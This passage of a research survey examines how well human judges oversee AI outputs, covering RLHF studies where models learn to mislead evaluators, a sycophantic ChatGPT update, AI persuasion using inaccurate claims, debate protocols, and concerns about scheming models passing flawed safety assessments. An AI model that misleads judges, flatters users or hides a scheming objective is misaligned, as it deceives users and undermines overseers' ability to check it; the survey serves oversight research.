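They repeated only the version with general preferences and did not show the new answers to human judges. They also found that the software had cut off roughly a third of the programming problems. A limit on program length might have encouraged the dense code that confused people.

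*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that cut-off inputs are common in practice, and that they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because a person with little time can't check a long text either. That fairly describes a rushed judge, but their paper had presented the training as standard practice, and a model that isn't given most of the story can learn little except how to sound right.

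People did accept more wrong answers from these models, but the experiment probably exaggerates the effect of ordinary training. The rerun also suggests that training can favor honest answers when the model and the reward both have the information they need. Chandna and colleagues restored the story to both at once, so they can't tell how much of the improvement came from a better-informed judge.

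#### Later evidence

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that approval and misleading language rose together. After RLHF, the evaluator gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's responses, but all four kinds of misleading language became more common, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). On a separate set of political questions, the increases in misleading language ranged from about 4% to 10%.

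OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar problem in a released product. In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT made it flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes contributed to the problem along with other changes. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

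Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model "felt" slightly off, though they had not explicitly identified sycophancy. OpenAI released the new version after a small trial showed that users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The experts had noticed something that did not show up in the users' ratings, but could not describe it clearly enough to outweigh those ratings.

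### Mistakes that form a pattern

The number of mistakes a judge makes may matter less than whether those mistakes have something in common. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two small language models in 814 runs to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A model earned one point for an accepted answer, nothing for a rejected one and half a point for "I don't know". The judges were other AI models, an answer key, or artificial judges whose mistakes the researchers designed.

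One artificial judge accepted 35% of wrong answers, with no pattern to which ones. After the model was trained with this judge, 83% to 85% of its wrong answers to the training questions were accepted, because it had memorised which answers the judge accepted. This did not help the model on new questions, where the judge accepted 35% to 36% of its wrong answers, about the rate expected by chance.

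Mistakes about a whole category had a much larger effect. One AI judge tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The model answered only 12 such questions correctly among the 750 used in training, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model said "I don't know" to 98% of the other questions of this kind that it could previously answer, even though none of them had appeared in training. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it answered 94% of the refused questions correctly, so training hadn't erased the information.

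To check the cause, Yue and Vance copied another judge's verdicts and changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers. The model refused 31% of the former capitals when the judge rejected none of the 12, 85% when it rejected four, and 97% when it rejected them all. The loss did not show up in the model's overall accuracy or its overall rate of saying "I don't know".

These judges wrongly rejected answers, whereas the expert in the worked example wrongly accepts them. But answer style also carried over. When an artificial judge rewarded long answers, the model gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. This makes the habits of Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers, who missed most of the errors in authoritative prose, especially risky, because a model can use an authoritative tone on any subject. An expert who made the same number of unrelated mistakes would probably do less damage.

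A judge's knowledge of more individual facts helped surprisingly little. Compared with having the model grade itself against its own most common answer, training with the answer key or a much stronger judge corrected only about one more answer in a hundred on new questions. For a developer, the main benefit of an expert judge may therefore be fewer blind spots, if experts do have fewer. The experiment used small models, short questions and no human judges, so it can't show how many blind spots human experts have.

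### Persuasive AI and expert listeners

A long list of facts can also persuade people, whether or not the facts are true. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, listeners rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. The table gives the change in agreement relative to people who had chatted about something unrelated.

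| Human persuaders | Change in listeners' agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, AI raised more than three times as much real money for charity as professional canvassers did.

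AI's lead seems to come from how much it can write. Its average reply contained 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held AI to human lengths and speeds, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

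The experts in this study were the persuaders, and the listeners were ordinary participants in online surveys, so the study doesn't show that AI can mislead expert judges. The closest evidence is that AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among listeners who knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less. This is weak evidence about specialists, and it doesn't show how far AI moved the better-informed listeners in total.

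Listeners were also giving an opinion about a policy, so changing their minds wasn't necessarily a mistake. A specialist checking a proof or a diagnosis has a right answer to find, and may know which of the 37 or so claims in a typical AI conversation are false. But she might be as easily impressed as the listeners were by claims outside her field.

### Procedures that allow for some human error

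Even very good judges will probably still make some systematic errors. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Irving asks how an oversight procedure could reach safe conclusions despite them. He assumes that people answer at most a small share, ε, of questions wrongly, and that nobody knows which ones.

His procedure is a form of debate. One AI system, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and another, Bob, tries to refute her. Where her argument depends on a human judgement, Bob may replace the human answer with any other answer, but his replacements must follow a rule that covers no more than a fraction ε of all questions. With ideal players, Alice wins only if her argument would hold under any set of human errors within that limit.

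Suppose Alice argues that a drug is safe. If her whole case depends on one expert's verdict that a single trial was well run, Bob can win by overturning that verdict, even if the expert was right. But if she has several independent kinds of evidence, he may not be able to overturn enough of them.

Bob's rule would be too long to write down, so Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob before the debate and asking it, one question at a time, whether to reject the human answer. Testing the copy on a sample of questions would show whether it rejects too many human answers.

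The main difficulty is deciding which set of questions ε is a share of. Suppose people are right about 99% of the questions they ordinarily encounter. AI debaters might steer towards strange, rare questions that all fall within the other 1%. People could then be wrong about everything the debate depends on, despite being reliable in general. The expert in the worked example has the same problem, since she was accurate only on the answers the model gave before training.

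Researchers could instead measure ε on the questions that trained debaters ask. These questions are easy to record, but this approach requires the much stronger assumption that people are right about nearly all of them.

A reader's comment on the post raises a related objection. If a debate is about one computer program, the relevant human answers may be a tiny share of all possible answers. Bob could overturn all of them, so Alice would lose even when she was right, unless she could prove her claim without human help.

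It is also hard to measure ε when nobody knows the right answers. A reply in the discussion suggests having larger teams, with more expertise and more time, answer some of the questions again. Experts would then be useful as occasional checkers as well as everyday judges, though they couldn't reveal mistakes the whole team shares. The reply also suggests raising ε until the procedure stops being useful, then lowering it a little. This sets the safety margin by what a developer can tolerate, and the reply acknowledges that this "isn't amazing".

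### When the output is safety research

Irving also co-wrote *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, which applies these concerns to AI agents that do safety research. Some researchers hope each generation of AI can help establish whether the next one is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden objective. People would approve the resulting safety assessment before releasing the new system. The paper argues that such an assessment could be convincing and badly wrong even if the agents doing the research weren't scheming.

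Part of the argument is that, as in the worked example, training on reviewers' approval removes the errors they notice and leaves the ones they miss. The agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Later research may rely on concepts that people can't understand.

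Even if reviewers judge every study correctly, they may combine the results badly. Suppose a model is initially as likely to be scheming as not, and each of ten studies alone would raise the odds that it isn't scheming to 3 to 1. If the studies are independent, the combined odds are 3¹⁰ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1. If they all depend on the same doubtful assumption, together they may be worth little more than one study, which would leave about a 25% chance that the model is scheming. Agents that share training data and methods are likely to produce studies that share such assumptions.

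In most sciences, later work eventually exposes mistakes. A developer that trusts a mistaken safety assessment might release a dangerous system before the mistake is found. Bowkis and colleagues therefore consider better selection and training of judges "likely to be insufficient", because they see human judgement as fundamentally limited. They don't test this claim, and selection did help in forecasting. But forecasters predict events that don't depend on their beliefs, while a model trained on a judge's verdicts adapts to that judge.

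One objection is that human scientists also write to satisfy reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues agree that human research contains the same kind of error. They argue that training puts AI research under more pressure to win approval, but don't measure how much more.

Another objection is that today's agents aren't very good at hiding their mistakes. The experts in Kirgis and colleagues' study rejected both AI-written papers, and Bowkis and colleagues themselves say that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. This is reassuring about present systems, but no developer had trained the agents that wrote those papers on the experts' verdicts.

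Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful. He accepts that conceptual research is hard to evaluate, because people can do little more than think about it, but argues that AI agents could first do a great deal of experimental work to test and improve the evaluation methods. That would help if people can check the experiments reliably. Bowkis and colleagues point out that experiments also involve judgement, such as deciding which behaviour to look for and how to interpret what a model did.

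A proposed experiment would provide some evidence. One team would have an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would try to find the errors with the help of AI.

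## AI critiques and advice: help and over-reliance

A judge who can't find the errors in an output without help can ask an AI model to look for them. The judge then reads the model's advice alongside the output and makes the final decision. The advice might be a critique listing supposed faults, the model's own answer to the question, or its stated confidence. Sometimes the model giving the advice is the one that wrote the output.

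Advice can raise a judge's accuracy by pointing to a problem the judge can test or by supplying a reliable verdict to accept. Suppose a programmer reviews code that should open files only in one safe folder, and a critique warns that a user could get past the check by giving another folder a similar name. She might never have thought of this, but she can test it without having to trust the critic. If the critic only labels the code unsafe, she has nothing specific to test, but she may accept the label because the critic is usually right.

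Deferring like this helps if the critic is more accurate than she is, but she will also repeat its mistakes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that raters who get the answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer, which could cancel the benefit of involving a person.

### How good a judge must be to improve on the adviser

Suppose an AI adviser is right with probability a. A judge goes through its answers, corrects a share r of the wrong ones and spoils a share s of the right ones. Her accuracy is

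a(1 − s) + (1 − a)r,

which is higher than a only if r ÷ s is greater than a ÷ (1 − a).

To improve on the answers of an AI that is right 75% of the time, a judge has to be more than three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. If the AI is right 90% of the time, she has to be more than nine times as likely, and at 99%, more than 99 times. A judge whose skill stays the same can therefore go from improving the AI's answers to making them worse because the AI got better.

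A lower ratio may be acceptable if false acceptances do more harm than false alarms. A developer testing whether an AI is trustworthy can't just defer to it, however accurate it has been so far.

### Chatting with an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues tested the simplest form of help in a 2022 sandwiching experiment. People answered 100 multiple-choice questions while chatting with one of Anthropic's early language models, then another 100 alone. They saw the correct answer after each question.

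| Who answered | Exam questions | Questions about a long story |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, from earlier estimates | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did better than either people or the model alone. They reported asking the model for separate facts before asking for an answer, and asking whether each option was true or false in a new conversation. For the stories, they asked it for quotations and then looked for them in the text.

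It is less clear that these tactics explain the exam results. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that people were less likely to answer an exam question correctly if the conversation went beyond one turn. They suspect that much of the gain came from a simpler strategy, which is to answer if you know and otherwise take the model's word for it. (People probably also talk for longer about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern.)

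A rough calculation supports them. If people know about 43% of the answers and guess the rest from four options, they will score 57%. If they instead take the model's answer to the 57% of questions they don't know, and it is right on about 57% of those, they will score 76%, which is almost exactly what they scored. For the story questions, the same calculation gives 72%, about five points less than people achieved. People could check the model's quotations on those questions, so some of that gain may have come from checking.

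The strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't. Recchia and colleagues expect this advantage to shrink as models improve.

The model's help also raised people's average confidence on the exam questions from 54% to 80%, more than their accuracy justified. Even when the weighted vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible but false claims because they knew too little about the subject to object.

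The researchers excluded two people for doing too well. Working alone, those two scored 84% and 89%, higher than the other four scored on the same kind of question with the model's help and a vote. Two people are too few to prove much, but on these questions, finding someone unusually able might have worked better than giving ordinary participants an AI.

### Critiques that find real and imaginary faults

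In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI asked paid labellers to list the faults in short summaries of stories and articles. Those who also saw eight critiques written by a model found about 50% more faults than those working alone.

To check whether the extra faults were real, the researchers had other labellers write summaries that each contained a deliberate flaw. Labellers with the critiques found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those without them. The people who wrote these summaries judged 71% of the assisted group's criticisms valid, and 73% of the unassisted group's.

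Those percentages are nearly the same, but the assisted labellers wrote more criticisms. The number of valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, and the number of invalid ones, estimated from the percentages, rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

Labellers also rated the model's summaries lower with critiques (4.9 out of 7 on average) than without (5.6). They may have judged the summaries more accurately, but a person who has just read eight complaints might lower the rating even if most of the complaints are trivial. The critiques may therefore have made labellers stricter without improving their ability to tell good summaries from bad ones by as much as the results on planted flaws suggest.

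The labellers did not need special knowledge to check a critique against the text. Saunders and colleagues had also trained the critic on work by the same pool of labellers, so its help probably made them more thorough without giving them new expertise.

Reviewing code is more demanding for the judge. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to find bugs. The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors who helped train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' Python experience and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. They could run the code and consult manuals.

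CriticGPT still caught far more of the bugs that other contractors had deliberately inserted. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the human reviewers writing shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge, for example of a particular Python library. General experience with a language was apparently not the right expertise for many of these bugs. The researchers also say that some people could surely outperform the models, but they didn't look for such people.

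Contractors working with CriticGPT started from its critique and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted comments and less often added them. Their reviews were more complete than those contractors wrote alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than the reviews contractors wrote alone. So the contractors helped mainly by removing bad criticisms, though they missed some.

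CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. When it raised a problem, contractors who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who saw "flawless" answers without a critique gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. Part of the difference is probably because CriticGPT had picked out the worse answers, and part could be because the contractors deferred to it.

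Neither study shows that people's final verdicts became more accurate. Saunders and colleagues first asked labellers to compare answers, but found that task harder to work with. McAleese and colleagues assume that catching more bugs will lead to better-trained models, but admit this could be wrong if critics replace some human biases with new and consistent ones. Yue and Vance give a reason to take that possibility seriously. In their experiments, a model learned a judge's patterned mistakes far more readily than scattered ones.

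### Checking an adviser who is usually right

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments on topics that participants knew little about. In the first, 192 people recruited through Prolific each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban. For each question, they gave an answer, chatted with GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and could then change their answer. They knew that the model was usually right. When the researchers asked it the questions beforehand, it had answered exactly three of each person's four correctly.

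Participants were right 55% of the time before the chat and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by copying the model's answers.

They did catch some of the model's mistakes, reaching the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions it had got wrong (38%). But they also gave a wrong answer on roughly 100 of the 576 questions it had got right (18%). They were about twice as likely to correct a wrong answer as to reject a right one, but because the model was right 75% of the time, they needed to be more than three times as likely to be more accurate than it was. Not all the corrections were their own work, since the model argued for the correct answer in 20 of the 72 conversations despite having got it wrong before.

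Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but it seemed to help on questions the model had got wrong, which is some support for debate.

The researchers also tested participants' reasoning. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.25 with numeracy and 0.15 with skill at syllogisms, but no significant correlation with two other tests, including one of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Numeracy and skill at syllogisms no longer predicted accuracy once the researchers controlled for other factors. However, four questions are a very noisy measure of accuracy, so the true relationship could be much stronger.

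#### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

These results might be due to participants being rushed and unable to look anything up. For the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 British freelancers to answer 48 questions on much the same subjects over several weeks. The freelancers gave an initial opinion, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They weren't allowed to use other AI. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time.

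After this work, the freelancers were right 74% of the time. The half who had also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up scored 73%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions would send a non-expert in a useful direction.

The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, including people who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and favour information that fits what one already believes. For example, a wrong answer about contract law may include several true statements about contracts. Someone who looks these up and finds them all correct may conclude that the answer is correct too.

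Ten other people did the same research without any AI. On average they were about as accurate, at 73%, but their scores varied far more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 among those who saw GPT-4's answers without the suggestions. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%.

The four-point spread in scores is surprisingly small. If people answered 48 questions independently and were right 74% of the time, chance alone would produce a spread of about 6 points. The spread would be somewhat smaller if everyone found the same questions hard, but the simplest explanation is that many people were following the same adviser.

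If so, seeing an AI's answer may help weak judges but hold back strong ones. A study of ten people who weren't randomly assigned can't establish this. Still, a developer who has found exceptional judges should probably check how well they do without the AI's answer before showing it to them.

### Whether expertise protects against bad advice

Researchers have measured this best in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category for how suspicious it looked. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

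| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists' experience made almost no difference to their accuracy when the AI's advice was right, but when it was wrong, the most experienced were correct more than twice as often as the least experienced. Still, even very experienced radiologists got most of these cases wrong. A hospital that compared its staff only on cases where the AI was right would wrongly conclude that experience hardly mattered.

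Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, similarly reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with incorrect AI outputs more often than others do, and that people defer more when the output is hard to check. Expertise may help partly because specialists who can check a claim quickly have less need to take it on trust.

#### Citations that seem to support the answer

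Specialists can still make mistakes when AI advice comes with evidence that looks good. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* reports a 2026 study of 46 physicians working in dermatology, 20 of them with at least ten years' experience after residency. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw an AI's answer with passages from guidelines and textbooks, said whether each passage supported the AI's answer, and gave a final answer.

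Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. After the advice, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Some of this large net gain could have come from thinking about the question again. They still did no better than the AI would have done alone.

In 48 cases, the physician's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the cited passages supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

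The numbers are small, and the physicians rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so those already starting to agree with it may have rated them more generously. But if the pattern is real, these physicians were good at resisting advice that looked unsupported. They had more trouble noticing when a passage about the right disease or drug didn't establish the answer, which in this report's terms is a failure of judging skill despite plenty of domain expertise.

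Training people to use AI doesn't reliably solve the problem. The dermatology paper cites a study in which a language model's flawed suggestions made physicians less accurate even though they had been trained in AI literacy. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when pictures explained the AI's reasoning.

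#### How often bad advice does harm

Estimates of automation bias depend heavily on what researchers count. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists used an AI for 5,264 readings. By its strictest definition, adopting the AI's mistakes did harm in 12 readings, or 0.2% of the total. But the AI was wrong only 120 times, so a pathologist who received a wrong prediction had about a one in ten chance of being led into error by it.

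The second figure is more useful for oversight because it gives a better idea of what would happen if the AI were less accurate, or if someone had chosen its mistakes deliberately. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology study, automation bias occurred in about 7% of cases. Time pressure seemed to make the bias more severe but not more frequent, though there were too few cases to be sure about the frequency.

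Physicians can also lose accuracy by ignoring good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those who could consult a language model scored 76%, compared with 74% for those who couldn't, and the difference was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who didn't have access to it.

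*AI Consilium* also describes a newer randomised trial with better results. Physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources alone, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. But physicians using AI again had no clear advantage over the AI on its own.

### When people and AI do better together

Across many kinds of task, a person and an AI together usually do worse than the better of the two alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, the pair scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the two (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39).

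The average combines two different results. People working with the AI did better than people alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. We would expect this from the earlier formula, because a judge needs much less skill to improve on a weak adviser than on a strong one.

The human-AI combinations also did worse on decisions than on creating content, and judging an AI's output is a decision. However, when Vaccaro and colleagues analysed the experiments from 2022 and 2023 separately, they found no clear effect in either direction.

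More recent evidence suggests larger losses. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) reports a shortfall of 0.35 standard deviations (95% interval 0.18 to 0.52) from a review that updates itself as new experiments appear. Stronger AI in the newer experiments could explain the increase. But AI agents searched for the studies and extracted the results with very little human involvement, so the figure needs independent checking.

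These results suggest a more limited role for expert judges. They need to be more accurate than the AI only on some identifiable set of cases, and to spend their time on those.

### Giving people the cases the AI is unsure about

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried to find such a set. The task was to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences from replies by Google's Gemini was factually accurate. The reference answers came from carefully chosen human raters, so some may be wrong. The researchers built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the majority verdict. They measured its confidence as the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict.

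The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time. Prolific participants, whom the researchers selected for general competence rather than fact-checking skill, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. Based on these figures, it would seem best to leave people out of the fact-checking.

But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the cut-off that worked best on these same sentences, so the gain might be a little smaller on new ones. The approach also depends on the AI's confidence being low when it is wrong, because nobody checks its high-confidence verdicts.

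#### Evidence without a verdict

The researchers then tested nine ways to help people with the difficult sentences. Separate groups of about 70 raters saw different parts of the fact-checker's work.

When raters saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict together, they were much more accurate if the AI was right but significantly less accurate if it was wrong, so they gained nothing overall. Showing them only the AI's search results and quotations from those results worked better. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, raters who saw this evidence were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did about as well as raters without help (64.0% against 61.5%).

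In the dermatology study, by contrast, evidence that seemed to support a wrong answer was associated with physicians abandoning right ones. The results may differ because those physicians had seen the AI's answer before they assessed the evidence, whereas Jain and colleagues' raters had to work out for themselves what the quotations implied.

Hiding the verdict may matter more than another common precaution, asking judges for their own opinion before they see the AI's. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which asking first reduced over-reliance, but Recchia and colleagues' participants and the dermatologists all answered first and still adopted many of the AI's mistakes.

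#### Help that stopped helping

When people used the evidence to judge the difficult sentences and the AI judged the rest, overall accuracy rose again, from 89.3% to 91.3%. Some of this gain probably came from practice, because the researchers had collected the unassisted verdicts in an earlier round and many of the same people may have taken part in both.

A third round of experiments makes this more likely. The raters had checked many more sentences by then, and their unaided individual accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Combining their verdicts with the AI's gave 90.3% accuracy, nearly as high as the earlier result with the evidence, even though each sentence had fewer raters.

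The evidence no longer made a significant difference to these more practised raters' accuracy. Showing them everything the fact-checker had produced, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than giving them no help. A developer that trains its judges would therefore have to keep testing whether the AI's help still improves their judgments.

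## Debate, and how good its judge must be

An AI adviser that argues for a wrong answer will usually leave out the evidence against it, and a judge who doesn't know the subject may never find that evidence. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having a second AI find it. The judge picks the AI that gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser, so each AI gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues say only experiments can settle.

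### One debate, move by move

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One system, Alice, answers "Alaska", and the other, Bob, answers "Bali". Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the judge switches to Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, she concedes and Bali wins.

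The judge only had to decide whether each new fact changed which place was better, without having to remember the passport or know about the faster service herself.

The debate left out nearly everything else that matters about a holiday, such as the beaches and the cost. But if the cost had been a stronger objection to Bali than the passport, Alice would have done better to raise it. One line of argument between strong debaters is therefore evidence of how the other lines would have ended. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a beginner can't tell whether a master's move is good but can watch two masters finish a game and count the score. The inference from one line of argument to the others fails if the debaters overlook their best objections.

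Counting prime numbers is a more exact example. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 primes below one million, which is one too many. The judge can't count them all. The rules require Alice to say how many primes lie in each half of the range, and her two figures must add up to 78,499, so at least one of them is too high. Bob points to that half, and Alice has to split it again. After about 20 rounds a single number is left, which Alice counts as prime although it isn't. The judge only has to add pairs of figures and check one number.

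Irving and colleagues put this in general terms. Let H(q, x) = 1 mean that the judge accepts answer x to question q. A judge who can only check answers can handle questions where a correct answer, once found, is easy to recognise:

∃x H(q, x) = 1 ("there is an x that the judge accepts").

If Bob may reply with y, Alice needs an answer that survives every possible reply:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1.

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the judge can do any calculation that a computer finishes in reasonable time, and the number of turns may grow with the size of the question, perfect debaters can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that, for any problem such a debate can decide, the number of steps the judge needs grows only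 with the logarithm of the problem's size.

A judge may not even need to understand all the words. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute about a proof in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. Both debaters accept that the "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. But Alice, one of the debaters, denies that the free functor is unique. Someone who has never heard of a functor can still see that Alice is wrong. Irving and colleagues expect this example to leave readers uneasy, and ask whether people are good at checking statements full of words they don't know.

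### Strong and weak judges

The proofs assume a judge who never gets the final step wrong, but people sometimes do. Irving and Askell conjectured in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that debate amplifies the judge's reasoning habits, good or bad. A judge who checks claims and gives up a belief once someone exposes the error in it should reach better answers than she could alone. But if she readily accepts arguments for what she already believes, the debater that supplies them will win, and training will produce more of them. If they are right, there is a threshold of judging ability above which debate works and below which it fails.

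A toy model shows how a threshold could arise. Suppose a debate has nine exchanges, the judge picks the honest side in each with the same probability, independently of the others, and whoever wins most exchanges wins the debate. A judge who gets 60% of exchanges right will get about 73% of debates right, but one who gets 40% of exchanges right will get only about 27% of debates right, so debate makes the second judge less accurate. Real exchanges aren't independent, and a single one can settle the matter, so the model shows only that debate could amplify small differences between judges.

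Irving and Askell called the threshold "only intuition" and gave two reasons why it might not hold. The range of abilities around it could be very wide. In the toy model, a judge who is right about 52% of exchanges gets about 55% of debates right, which a small experiment couldn't distinguish from guessing. The threshold could also differ so much between questions that even strong judges would fall below it on many of them. Irving and Askell did not claim to know whether most people are above or below it.

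In their first trial with expert debaters, two theoretical computer scientists debated whether two classes of problem, P and BPP, are probably equal. (P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly, and BPP those it can solve quickly if it may use randomness and occasionally make a mistake.) One expert was lying, and the layperson judging the debate picked the liar because of a misunderstanding of the question. The misunderstanding would have been easy to correct, but the judge said very little during the debate, so the honest expert never learned of it.

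In a second debate, on how fast quantum computers can solve a certain logic problem, the judge could comment and ask questions throughout. That judge and several others who read the transcript all identified the honest expert. Two informal debates on different questions prove very little, and Irving and Askell didn't offer the transcript as data. But the first judge misunderstood the question, and letting judges speak would be a much easier remedy for that than finding cleverer judges.

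### Debates about a story

The first larger experiments used multiple-choice questions about long stories. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave people limited time with the story, plus one written argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. The arguments did not make them more accurate.

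The researchers then added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They tested 32 freelance judges in a pilot and kept the best 16. The judges had up to five minutes for each verdict, during which they could read the story, and they could abstain. With short quotations from the story but no arguments, they chose the right answer 74.8% of the time, compared with 72.8% when they also saw the arguments and 72.2% after the rebuttals. Wrong answers rose from about 17% to 21%. When the researchers paid judges more for abstaining if unsure, the small disadvantage of seeing arguments nearly disappeared. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant.

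The arguments weren't obviously bad, since two people rated a sample of them and the average was above 7 out of 10. The researchers chose the better half of a group of freelancers as judges, but that was apparently not enough to make debate useful here. They didn't put the other 16 freelancers through the main experiment, so the study doesn't show whether weaker judges would have done worse with arguments than without.

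Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used questions from the same collection and got a better result. Their judges couldn't read the story. They saw only what the debaters wrote and the quotations the debaters chose, which the software marked as genuine. Judges could ask questions and decide when to end the debate, and they learned the right answer afterwards. The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. At least 15 had debated competitively, including 12 undergraduates on New York University's debate team.

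The comparison was consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong half the time. Judges earned points according to

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability they finally gave to the right answer and t the number of times they chose to continue. A judge who gave the right answer 90% after two extra rounds would score −0.25, while one who gave it 10% would score −3.42. Answering "50%" at the start and going home scores −1.

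| Who argued | Sessions | Judges' accuracy | Average rounds | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people (debate) | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| One person (consultancy) | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
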